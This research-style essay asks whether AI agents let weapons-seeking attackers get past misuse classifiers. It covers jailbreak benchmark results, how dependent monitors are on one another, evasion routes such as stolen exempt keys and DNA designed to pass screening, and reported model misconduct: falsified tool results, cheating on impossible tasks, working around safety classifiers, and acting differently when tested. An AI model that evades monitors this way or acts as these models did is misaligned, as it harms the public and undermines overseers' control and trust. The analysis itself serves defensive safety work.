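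Having different teams build the monitors isn't enough on its own to make them fail independently. Littlewood describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of a program, in which many versions shared the same fault in several instances. Programmers had hoped that such versions would fail independently, so that a system could run several and take a vote. But some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same hard cases wrong. Classifier teams could easily have the same trouble, since an exchange that looks like ordinary research would be difficult for any of them.

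Deliberately using different methods works better. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, show that it makes several versions less likely to fail together. In theory, the versions can fail together even less often than independent ones would, if one method tends to succeed where the other fails. A monitor that sees only requests and another that sees only answers might work like this to some extent, because wording that disguises a request may not disguise the answer.

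How the company connects the checks also matters. In a two-stage design like that of Anthropic's current classifiers, the first stage uses less compute, and the stronger second stage checks only what the first one flags. The second stage reduces false alarms but doesn't give the company another chance to catch an attacker whom the first stage missed.

The most valuable checks may be those that use evidence from outside the conversation, which often appears only late in a task. For example, a DNA supplier that screens its orders never sees the prompt that jailbroke the agent, so the jailbreak has no direct effect on the screening. If such a check catches half of attackers, whichever jailbreak they used, then with strong dependence over the first 100 steps, adding it raises the share caught from 23% to about 62%. Getting the same improvement from more checks by the original monitor would take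 about a million times as many calls. But the late check helps only if it comes before the harm is done, and some tasks may end with a file that no outside supplier sees.

A company can't assume that its checks are independent. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that engineers could not treat separately written programs as independent without evidence, and that no feasible experiment could supply that evidence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Independence is easier to test in AI safeguards because the catch rates are much less extreme. Redwood Research's proposed test with 50 varied queries would distinguish the three cases quite well. Out of ten teams, the company should expect to catch about nine if the checks are independent, seven with moderate dependence and two with strong dependence.

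This works only if the company tests whole sequences with a range of different jailbreaks. Ten teams that all use the same jailbreak would tell the company little about other jailbreaks. A test on 500 unrelated single queries could measure the average catch rate very accurately without showing whether one query getting through makes the others more likely to get through. The teams would have to run agents as well as ask questions, since a jailbreak may work differently over a long series of tool uses.

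### When the many-queries argument still works

The argument fails if one event removes every check. A jailbreak that always works would do this, as would access to an account that the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers, including a major life sciences company that can use up to 10,000 exemptions. An attacker who stole an exempt customer's key could run an agent for any number of steps without facing those classifiers. Anthropic considers this unlikely. It looks for leaked keys and monitors how trusted customers use their access.

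The company also gets only one chance to catch an attacker if it checks only the human's messages and the agent needs just one. With a 5% catch rate, it then catches 5% of attackers, regardless of how the jailbreaks vary. The company can address this by checking the agent's calls, but the benefit depends on how independent those checks are.

The argument also fails, for a different reason, when a project needs little help. Thezvi objects that only one or a few bottlenecks may be holding someone up, and that a single interaction could remove them. Such a project would never have had many checks to pass, with or without an agent. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but a single answer could still be dangerous.

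When a company does check each call, but with one classifier that reads much the same text every time, the argument is weaker, though it doesn't fail completely. How much weaker depends on the jailbreaks. An 84% chance of being caught would still deter many people, particularly if being caught meant a referral to the police. A 23% chance probably wouldn't deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. The average catch rate doesn't show which of these chances a company has, so the 5% in the original argument is not enough to support its 99.4%.

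The argument holds if later checks can catch what earlier ones missed and the company can stop the task in time. Later checks can do this only if jailbreaks work inconsistently, or if the checks rely on different models and different evidence. Using an agent could then even leave the attacker worse off. The company gets a record of the intermediate steps when an agent does the whole job, whereas a chatbot user can do much of the planning on paper, where the company never sees it.

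## Does an agent carry on through a harmful task once the first instruction succeeds?

One successful instruction can replace many queries only if the agent then does the rest of the work. An agent that accepts a harmful task might still refuse at a later step or finish the task badly. Researchers have tested for both, mostly on short tasks. Most of these tests measure the model's own refusals rather than the effect of any classifiers a company may run alongside it.

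### Short tasks after one jailbreak

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first set of tests in which a user directly asks an agent to do something harmful in several steps. They wrote 110 tasks, then expanded the set to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. The tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, drugs and terrorism, but chemical and biological weapons are not a category. Each task needs between two and eight different tools. The tools are imitations, so an agent that uses the email tool doesn't send a real email. The tester sends one instruction and never replies, so every task is a small case of compression.

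For each task, the team wrote a list of conditions, such as using the right tools in the right order. An agent that meets some of them gets partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The team also wrote a harmless version of each task to see how well the agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the harmful tasks, and GPT-4o refused about half. The team then took one jailbreak that had worked on chatbots, made minor changes, and tried it on all 15 models. The results for seven of them on the 264 tasks in the public test set follow.

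| Model | Refused without the jailbreak | Refused with it | Score on harmful tasks it did not refuse, with the jailbreak | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 41.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
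| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

For several of the strongest models of 2024, one successful instruction was usually enough to get the agent to finish a short task. A fixed jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score over all the harmful tasks, counting refusals, from 13.5% to 68.7%. But the same jailbreak had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 405B and made Claude 3 Haiku refuse more often. An attacker who adapted the jailbreak to each model would probably do better.

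An attacker can also rerun the agent with little effort by resending the same message. When the team ran each task five times and kept the best score, GPT-4o's average rose from 70.7% to 83.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 79.7%. However, the team's grader picked out the best run, and a real attacker would have to identify it without the grader.

The models are now old, and the paper does not describe any classifiers between the testers and the models, so the results are best read as evidence about refusal training. They show that a jailbreak can keep working through several tool uses, but not that it would keep working through a hundred or get past a company's other safeguards.

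### Agents refuse less than chatbots

In the same paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared agents with chatbots. For 76 of the tasks, they wrote similar chat requests that a model could answer in one reply without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50% of the agent tasks. With the jailbreak, it refused 31.8% in chat and 9.1% as an agent. The gap was wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which with the jailbreak refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. But Claude 3 Haiku with the jailbreak refused more often as an agent than in chat.

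The chat requests and agent tasks were similar but not identical, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap. The team thinks the gap arose because developers had done most of their refusal training in chat, and this training only partly carried over to tool use.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 274 papers, supports this explanation. It concluded that a model's refusal training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. It also covers agents that security researchers built to attack computer systems, a task that the models inside those agents often refuse when asked directly. About two in five of the attacks in the survey work at least as well on agents as on the underlying model.

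The survey is less useful for judging how large the difference is. It covers cybersecurity rather than weapons, and it includes attacks by outsiders who plant instructions in material that an innocent user's agent reads, which differ from cases where the person controlling the agent gives it a harmful task. Shahriar and colleagues also note that the field's only measure for comparing studies is the share of attacks that succeed.

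These studies suggest that refusal training may be less likely to stop an agent than a chatbot. If an attacker switches from chat to an agent, even a company that checks every call may therefore have to rely more on its other checks.

### Refusal rates for newer models

Anthropic's recent models refuse plain harmful requests much more often than most models did in 2024. Anthropic ran several tests of malicious agent use on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, and counted a run as a success if the model refused.

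| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Size | Extra safeguards | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding | 150 requests | None | 99.3% |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | 49 requests, 10 runs each | None | 83.2% |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | 49 requests, 10 runs each | Extra instructions and reminders | 99.6% |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks, 2 runs each | None | 88.3% |

The extra safeguards for Claude Code were instructions to the model, not classifiers. One set is present from the start. The other is a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious, which appears whenever the agent reads one. This gives the model new reasons to refuse after it has begun work. Together, they cut the number of runs the model did not refuse from about 82 out of 490 to two. They also slightly raised its success rate on legitimate requests, from 91.8% to 95.6%.

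Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that similar instructions could help even against a jailbreak. When they told GPT-4o to refuse malicious requests, its refusal rate under the jailbreak rose from 13.6% to 89.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 16.7% to 67%, but Mistral Large 2 still refused nothing. They had developed the jailbreak without these instructions, however, and cautioned that an attacker might find one that worked better against them. The measures in Claude Code are also specific to that product, so someone who connects the model to their own tools would not necessarily face them.

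None of the figures in the table above comes from a jailbroken model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate for plain harmful requests was 85%, but a jailbreak cut it to 17%. In 2026, Mia and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on two small models and also found that strong resistance to plain harmful requests did not mean that a model would resist jailbreaks.

More recent models seem to have improved further. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, although it also refuses more requests that it should accept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested. It also refused to run online influence campaigns. Anthropic says that its tests of Opus 5 include safeguards unless it states otherwise, but it uses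 "safeguards" to mean both the model's training and outside checks.

### Computer use

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking buttons and typing into ordinary programs. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that new tests showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when they worked this way. In some cases the models knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes, though only in small ways.

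The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes one of these results and quotes Anthropic's explanation. Some kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer when the same model only exchanged text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when the model worked through a graphical interface. This suggests that a model's refusals depend partly on the form of the task, not just on how harmful it is.

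The finding matters because chemical weapons are much closer to the threat discussed here than fraud or copyright are. But it comes from pilot tests, and the assessment did not include safeguards outside the model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the same work. An agent that gives small support to a chemical weapons effort also can't necessarily carry one through.

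A Claude model reviewed the evidence as part of the Opus 4.6 assessment and reached a similar conclusion about tool use in general. It wrote that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but had not fully extended this to tool use. Anthropic called the review largely fair but does not treat Claude as an independent authority on such questions.

Refusal rates in real use could also be somewhat lower than in tests. Models sometimes work out that they are being tested, and Anthropic says this moderately affects how willing Opus 4.6 is to cooperate with misuse. When the company suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing a test, cooperation with misuse rose modestly, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

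### Refusals partway through a task

Andriushchenko and colleagues say that jailbroken models commonly begin a harmful reply, then recover and refuse to continue. In chat, the refusal may come too late because the user already has the information, but an agent's refusal can still prevent all the later steps. For example, an agent that drafts a message but refuses to send it has done much less harm than one that sends it.

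Some refusals are less obvious. After an initial tool call, GPT-4o sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when told to encourage it, or sent a respectful message when the task called for an abusive one. The agent appears to carry on but doesn't do what the attacker wanted, and an attacker who doesn't read the result closely might not notice.

The *AgentHarm* refusal rates cover refusals at any point in a task, whether before the first tool use or after several, and the timing matters a lot for longer tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7% of tasks despite the jailbreak. If it refused only at the first call, it would get through about 83% of 100-call tasks without refusing. If instead each short task took four calls and the model was equally likely to refuse at each one, whatever had happened before, the chance of a refusal would be about 4.5% per call, and it would get through only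 about 1% of 100-call tasks.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, and some evidence suggests that later refusals become less likely. Anthropic looked at a large sample of conversations from its website and app that users had rated or classifiers had flagged. It found many cases in which a user gradually persuaded Claude to do something it would have refused at the start, and far fewer in which Claude did something similar early in the conversation. Anthropic also observes, when discussing a test about self-harm, that a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies it reads as its own, which makes it harder to change course.

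Chat is an imperfect comparison for agents because a person kept pushing in those conversations, whereas an agent working alone may get no further messages from the user. The agent's record of earlier steps might have a similar effect, since every harmful step is in the prompt for the next one. But later steps can also make a harmful purpose clearer, especially if the original request was vague. The evidence from chat does not show which effect is stronger over a long agent task.

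Defenders are better off if a model objects before it starts a task. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to do this better than Sonnet 4.6, at least in conversation. Anthropic says it raises concerns about the purpose of a request earlier, for instance by asking what a document is for before writing it. A person with a harmful purpose could lie in reply, but they would have to send another message, which gives the company another chance to notice the misuse.

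A late refusal can also make a system look safer than it was, because a test that reads only the final answer may count a task as stopped even if earlier steps were unsafe. Mia and colleagues therefore measured unsafe planning, reasoning, memory and tool use separately from the final answer. For a weapons project, a file the agent saved before refusing could matter more than the refusal.

One successful jailbreak could influence tasks the attacker hasn't yet started if it leaves harmful content in the agent's memory. Mia and colleagues' survey of attacks includes cases in which such content affects what an agent does in a later session. They consider the evidence limited, partly because the agent has to retrieve the content before it can have any effect.

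Classifiers may not end a task either, if the agent looks for another way to finish it. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, 100 tasks of 100 completions each would average fewer than one attempt in total.

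That average includes a lot of ordinary work, in which classifiers may rarely have blocked anything. It does not show what an agent does after a block, when the risk is greatest. When a classifier blocks a request to a chatbot, the attacker has to think of a new wording and send it. If an agent makes the next attempt itself, the attacker may not have to do anything, though the company could still notice the repeated blocks.

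### Does a jailbreak make the work worse?

*AgentHarm* concluded that jailbroken agents largely keep their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost exactly the same on the harmful tasks it carried out as on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful ones and 89.9% on the harmless ones. Even this 5.7-point loss could become serious over a long task.

As a rough illustration, suppose the scores are the chance of completing a four-step task, and an error at any step ruins the task. A jailbroken GPT-4o would then be about 1.6% less likely to succeed at each step than on harmless work. Over 100 steps, its chance of success would be only about a fifth of what it would be on harmless work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its much smaller loss, would keep about 97% of its chance.

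This calculation underestimates agents that can correct their own mistakes. The imitation tools in *AgentHarm* return error messages so that an agent can try something else. GPT-4o recovered from errors better than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which more often invented the information it needed or used tools out of order. The scores also give partial credit, so they are not probabilities of success. The harmless versions do not always match the harmful tasks in difficulty. Claude 3 Opus scored about ten points higher on the harmful tasks it did not refuse than on the harmless versions, but this is not evidence that a jailbreak improves a model.

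The results are less favourable to the attacker on harder work. The two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on difficult science questions each reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy by at least a third. A jailbreak may take up some of the model's attention or force it to express its answers awkwardly. That might matter little when the model looks something up and sends an email, but a lot when it reasons through a technical problem. However, the experiments on easier and harder tasks used different models and jailbreaks, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference in results.

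Both kinds of evidence bear on a weapons project, because it would include easy clerical steps as well as hard scientific ones. An agent could get through the easy steps but make serious mistakes in the hard ones. This might be worse for a non-expert than a refusal, which at least shows them where the help stopped.

Agents also make some of these mistakes without any jailbreak. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes falsifies the results of tools that fail or respond unexpectedly. Anthropic also tested the model on deliberately impossible coding problems. It used an illegitimate workaround about half the time instead of reporting that the problem was impossible, and 23% of the time when its instructions discouraged cheating. These were tests on code, but an invented result in a long research task could affect every step that depended on it.

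An agent that carries on may not be making progress. In a test, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 5 with no safeguards, which needed no jailbreak, was still well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own. The ordinary version refused the same kind of task. A jailbreak that removed those refusals would therefore have given the attacker an agent that was willing but not yet able to do the whole job.

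### The missing test

None of the results above measures how far a jailbroken agent gets through a task of 100 calls while a company's classifiers and monitors are running. One jailbreak would have to replace many queries under those conditions. Results from the shorter tests can't simply be extrapolated to 100 calls, because how far the agent gets depends heavily on whether its refusals are concentrated at the start.

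A useful test would record what happened at each call, including refusals, blocks and further attempts by the agent. If most runs that pass the first few calls also pass the next 90, later checks add little, as in the Beta model when dependence is strong. The test would not need a huge number of runs. With the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 runs of a 100-call task would produce about 42 completions if all the refusals came at the first call, but probably one or none if a refusal was equally likely at every call.

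The testers would also need several different jailbreaks, and they should grade the finished work against the same agent's work on a harmless task of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise, they might count a long but useless report as a success for the attacker, or miss a useful file the agent saved before it refused.

A company could test this without a real weapons project by choosing a harmless technical subject, training its agent and classifiers to treat that subject as forbidden, and seeing how far a jailbroken agent got. The results might not transfer perfectly to biology or chemistry, but the company could publish them with much less risk. For the short tasks researchers have already run, the logs should show where each agent stopped, so publishing the number that stopped at each step would not require new tests.

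## How much of a weapons pathway can an agent carry out?

A jailbreak can remove an agent's refusals but can't give it abilities it lacks, so one instruction replaces many queries only for the steps the agent can finish. When the agent gets stuck, the attacker has to send another query, which gives the company another chance to notice.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can finish comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred software tasks and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. Agents are typically several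 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it runs.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

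The most recent of these figures are also the least certain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left little to measure it against. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

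Other estimates differ widely. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real jobs. METR's chart shows Mythos Preview succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert might do the same work up to ten times faster. Naam also reports a much higher estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used an internal Anthropic index to put the most powerful models at 30 to 40 hours. A 16-hour horizon is reasonable for calculations about clean software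 tasks, but it could be badly wrong for anything else.

### From a horizon to a chance of success

A weapons project would take much longer than 16 hours, so the question is how quickly success falls off beyond the horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose a task consists of many small steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and its chance of failing is the same in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon h is the half-life. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

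2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. With h = 16 hours, an agent would complete a 40-hour task (one working week) about 18% of the time and a 160-hour task about 0.1% of the time.

Ord has since abandoned this model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k, so that the chance of success becomes

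2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the rate of failure falls the longer a task runs. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's own curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches the 4 and 16 hours given for Mythos Preview. The three formulas give these chances of success when h is 16 hours.

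| Human working time | Constant rate of failure | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 60 to 90 for the longest task. If 200 attackers each set an agent a 160-hour task, the constant-rate formula implies that probably none would get a finished result, while the other implies that about 13 would. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than his own, but few of the tasks behind either curve are long enough to show which is right. If horizons keep growing at METR's rates, they will double twice in six to nine months, which would raise even the constant-rate estimate for a 160-hour task from 0.1% to 18%.

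A falling curve can appear even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each kind. The long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones, so its average success rate falls more slowly than the constant-rate formula predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve alone can't be used to distinguish this from real improvement during a task. The failure rate could even rise during a task without this being visible in the curve. When Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks, five frontier models in METR's older data showed signs of a rising rate, though the result for newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

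The explanation matters a great deal to someone who plans to try again, but not to someone who starts one long task and leaves it to run, because the chance of success in that single attempt is the same either way.

### Retries and human help

METR's data suggest that retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent. With independent attempts, an agent with an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task would succeed at least once in five attempts 62% of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, one run would complete half of all the tasks, ten runs would complete about two-thirds, and further runs would add almost nothing. If each run instead had an independent 50%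 chance of success on every task, ten runs would complete 99.9%. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, similarly found that repeated runs all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

Dividing the task makes success more likely. Suppose a person splits a 40-hour task into five 8-hour parts, checks each part, and reruns a failed part up to twice. Under the constant-rate formula, the agent has a 71% chance of completing each part on the first try. If the tries are independent, it has a 97% chance of completing each part within three tries and an 88% chance of finishing all five, compared with 18% for a single run of the whole task. For a 160-hour task split into 20 parts, the chance rises from 0.1% to 60%.

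This help offsets some of the reduction in queries. Finishing the shorter task this way takes about seven instructions on average, and the longer one takes about 27. The second figure is close to the dozens of queries that Anthropic assumed a non-expert would need from a chatbot. If the company checked only the instructions and had an independent 5% chance of catching each one, it would catch about 30% of people doing the shorter task and 75% of those doing the longer one, but only 5% of those who sent a single instruction. On a task of several weeks, an attacker using agents with current time horizons can work reliably or send very few queries, but probably not both.

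The person also has to recognise which parts have failed. In software, an automatic test often does this. In biology, eight hours of mistaken work may look correct to someone without training, who would then build the next part on it. An expert's help is therefore worth much more than a novice's. Experts also gain much more from retries, because somebody has to pick out the attempt that worked.

Some projects may be easier than their total length suggests. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task. If a stage of a weapons project consists mostly of separate small jobs, the relevant time horizon is the length of the longest job. Nobody has published such a breakdown for a weapons pathway, and there are good reasons not to.

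### Why biology may be different

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. A weapons project would differ in all these respects. A failed experiment uses up materials and perhaps weeks, a supplier may ask questions, and no program can confirm that a plan will work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

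Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In biology, a model might recall in seconds what would take a student a week to find, yet be unable to do something that takes a technician a minute. A 16-hour horizon for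 software can't be converted into hours of biology work, so tests on biology itself are better evidence.

### Written plans

Anthropic's two-day planning trial is the clearest evidence that a model can help with the desk work. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the score of those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed scheme that covered the key steps.

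The plans made with Claude also contained substantially fewer critical failures, although every plan still had critical errors. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone, so this help seems fairly new.

A score of 63% does not mean that 63% of such plans would work. If a plan had ten essential steps and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time. The trial also tested people who could question the model for two days, not whether an agent could write an equally good plan from one instruction. Two days is about 16 hours of work, which would be near the limit of what the best agents of early 2026 could do in software, but an agent writing a plan gets no error messages to show its mistakes.

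Models also do well on questions about laboratory problems. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and compares models' answers with those of virologists working within their own speciality. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. OpenAI expects an attacker to need help with troubleshooting repeatedly, so these scores are a cause for concern. But each test question already describes the problem, while a person in a laboratory would have to notice it and describe it accurately enough to get a useful answer.

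Experts may be better able to use this help than novices. Google had specialists try to get help with a whole biological threat from Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6. According to Transformer's summary of the results, models generally speed up experts but confuse novices, because the models agree too readily, leave out details and show poor strategic judgement. An agent that works alone for longer could confuse novices more, since they would have more steps to check and fewer chances to question each one.

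### Hands-on skill

Researchers disagree about how far written help can replace laboratory experience. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills and habits that people learn through practice and rarely write down. If a project depends on this knowledge, even a perfect plan may be of little use to a novice.

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight participants, some of whom had Claude while others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. However, all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, and Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. The result is weak evidence either way because the trial had so few participants and the procedures were fairly basic.

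By contrast, Transformer reports that language models gave no significant advantage in a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site published in February 2026. In that trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some with a leading model from mid-2025 and some with the internet but no AI. Only 5–7% of either group completed the three core tasks, according to Transformer. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

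The trial is good evidence that novices found the work very hard with or without a model. It is weaker evidence that models give no help, because only around ten people completed the core tasks. If the two groups were about the same size, a trial this small would most likely not have detected a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%. The models are also more than a year old. Even so, a model more than doubled people's scores on paper in the planning trial, but a similar level of AI help produced no clear benefit when novices had to do the work.

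Better models may help more if, as Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggests, people call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, whereas a language model doesn't. This could explain the high scores in virology troubleshooting, but not how a model would help someone measure 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it. Some parts of the work may depend on scattered facts and others on manual skill, and knowing which usually stops a novice would do much to settle the dispute.

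An agent changes bench work much less than it changes planning, because it has to wait for a person at each step. Suppose a project takes 100 chatbot queries, 70 for desk work and 30 for problems at the bench. If an agent reduces the desk work to five instructions, the total falls to 35. If each query has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the company would catch 83% of attackers, down from 99.4%. But if the attackers used YouTube or a textbook for the bench work, they would send only the five instructions, and the company would catch 23%.

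### What developers conclude

Developers use this kind of evidence to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It called this a precaution, not a finding that the model gave them enough help to succeed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

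In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses known and novel weapons separately. For known chemical and biological weapons, it is concerned about individuals or small groups with limited resources, and it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It later raised this to low, after finding the gap in its filters on contractor platforms. For novel weapons, it is concerned about better-resourced teams, perhaps backed by experts, that might cause far more damage than COVID-19. It rated this risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help such teams make novel weapons, and could not give novices enough help to develop them.

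The rating for known weapons relies heavily on safeguards, because Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 highly knowledgeable in biology and chemistry. If agents make the safeguards easier to get past, that rating becomes less reliable even if the models learn no more biology. For novel weapons, Anthropic listed only continued monitoring of the models' capabilities as a protection, because it thought they were not yet capable enough. The rating for novel weapons becomes less reliable as models improve, and Anthropic has released several stronger ones since February, including Claude Opus 5.

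These judgements still involve a lot of guesswork. Anthropic has said it isn't sure how test results translate into help for a real attacker, and that secrecy limits what it knows about who the attackers might be.

According to Transformer, most evaluations measure how well a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, while Götting says that researchers understand the operational side less well. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, believes that far more would have died if the group had planned the release better. Delivery is physical, but much of its planning is logistics, which agents already do well in some settings. A developer that tests only production could therefore miss a stage where compression matters.

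### Buying materials

Purchasing is the first step of the desk work that involves people outside the AI company. A supplier of synthetic DNA can compare an order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for placing it.

Suppliers in the United States, however, have been free to skip this check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump rescinded it and issued his own, which would have extended the requirement beyond those researchers, but the government missed the deadline for the new rules. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no law yet required screening, though two senators had introduced a bill to make it compulsory. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that an attacker might not need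 to evade screening.

The share of suppliers that screen orders is a poor measure of how much protection screening gives. If 80% of suppliers screened, a customer who chose at random would usually face a check, but one who deliberately chose a supplier that didn't screen would face none. A company has a similar problem if it runs good classifiers on most of its traffic but leaves one route uncovered.

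Models may also be able to help with the evasion itself. Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.6 included a SecureBio test of whether a model could design DNA that would both pass screening and assemble correctly. The models could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. That is reassuring about the models of early 2026, but an agent could repeat its attempts wherever it had a way to check them.

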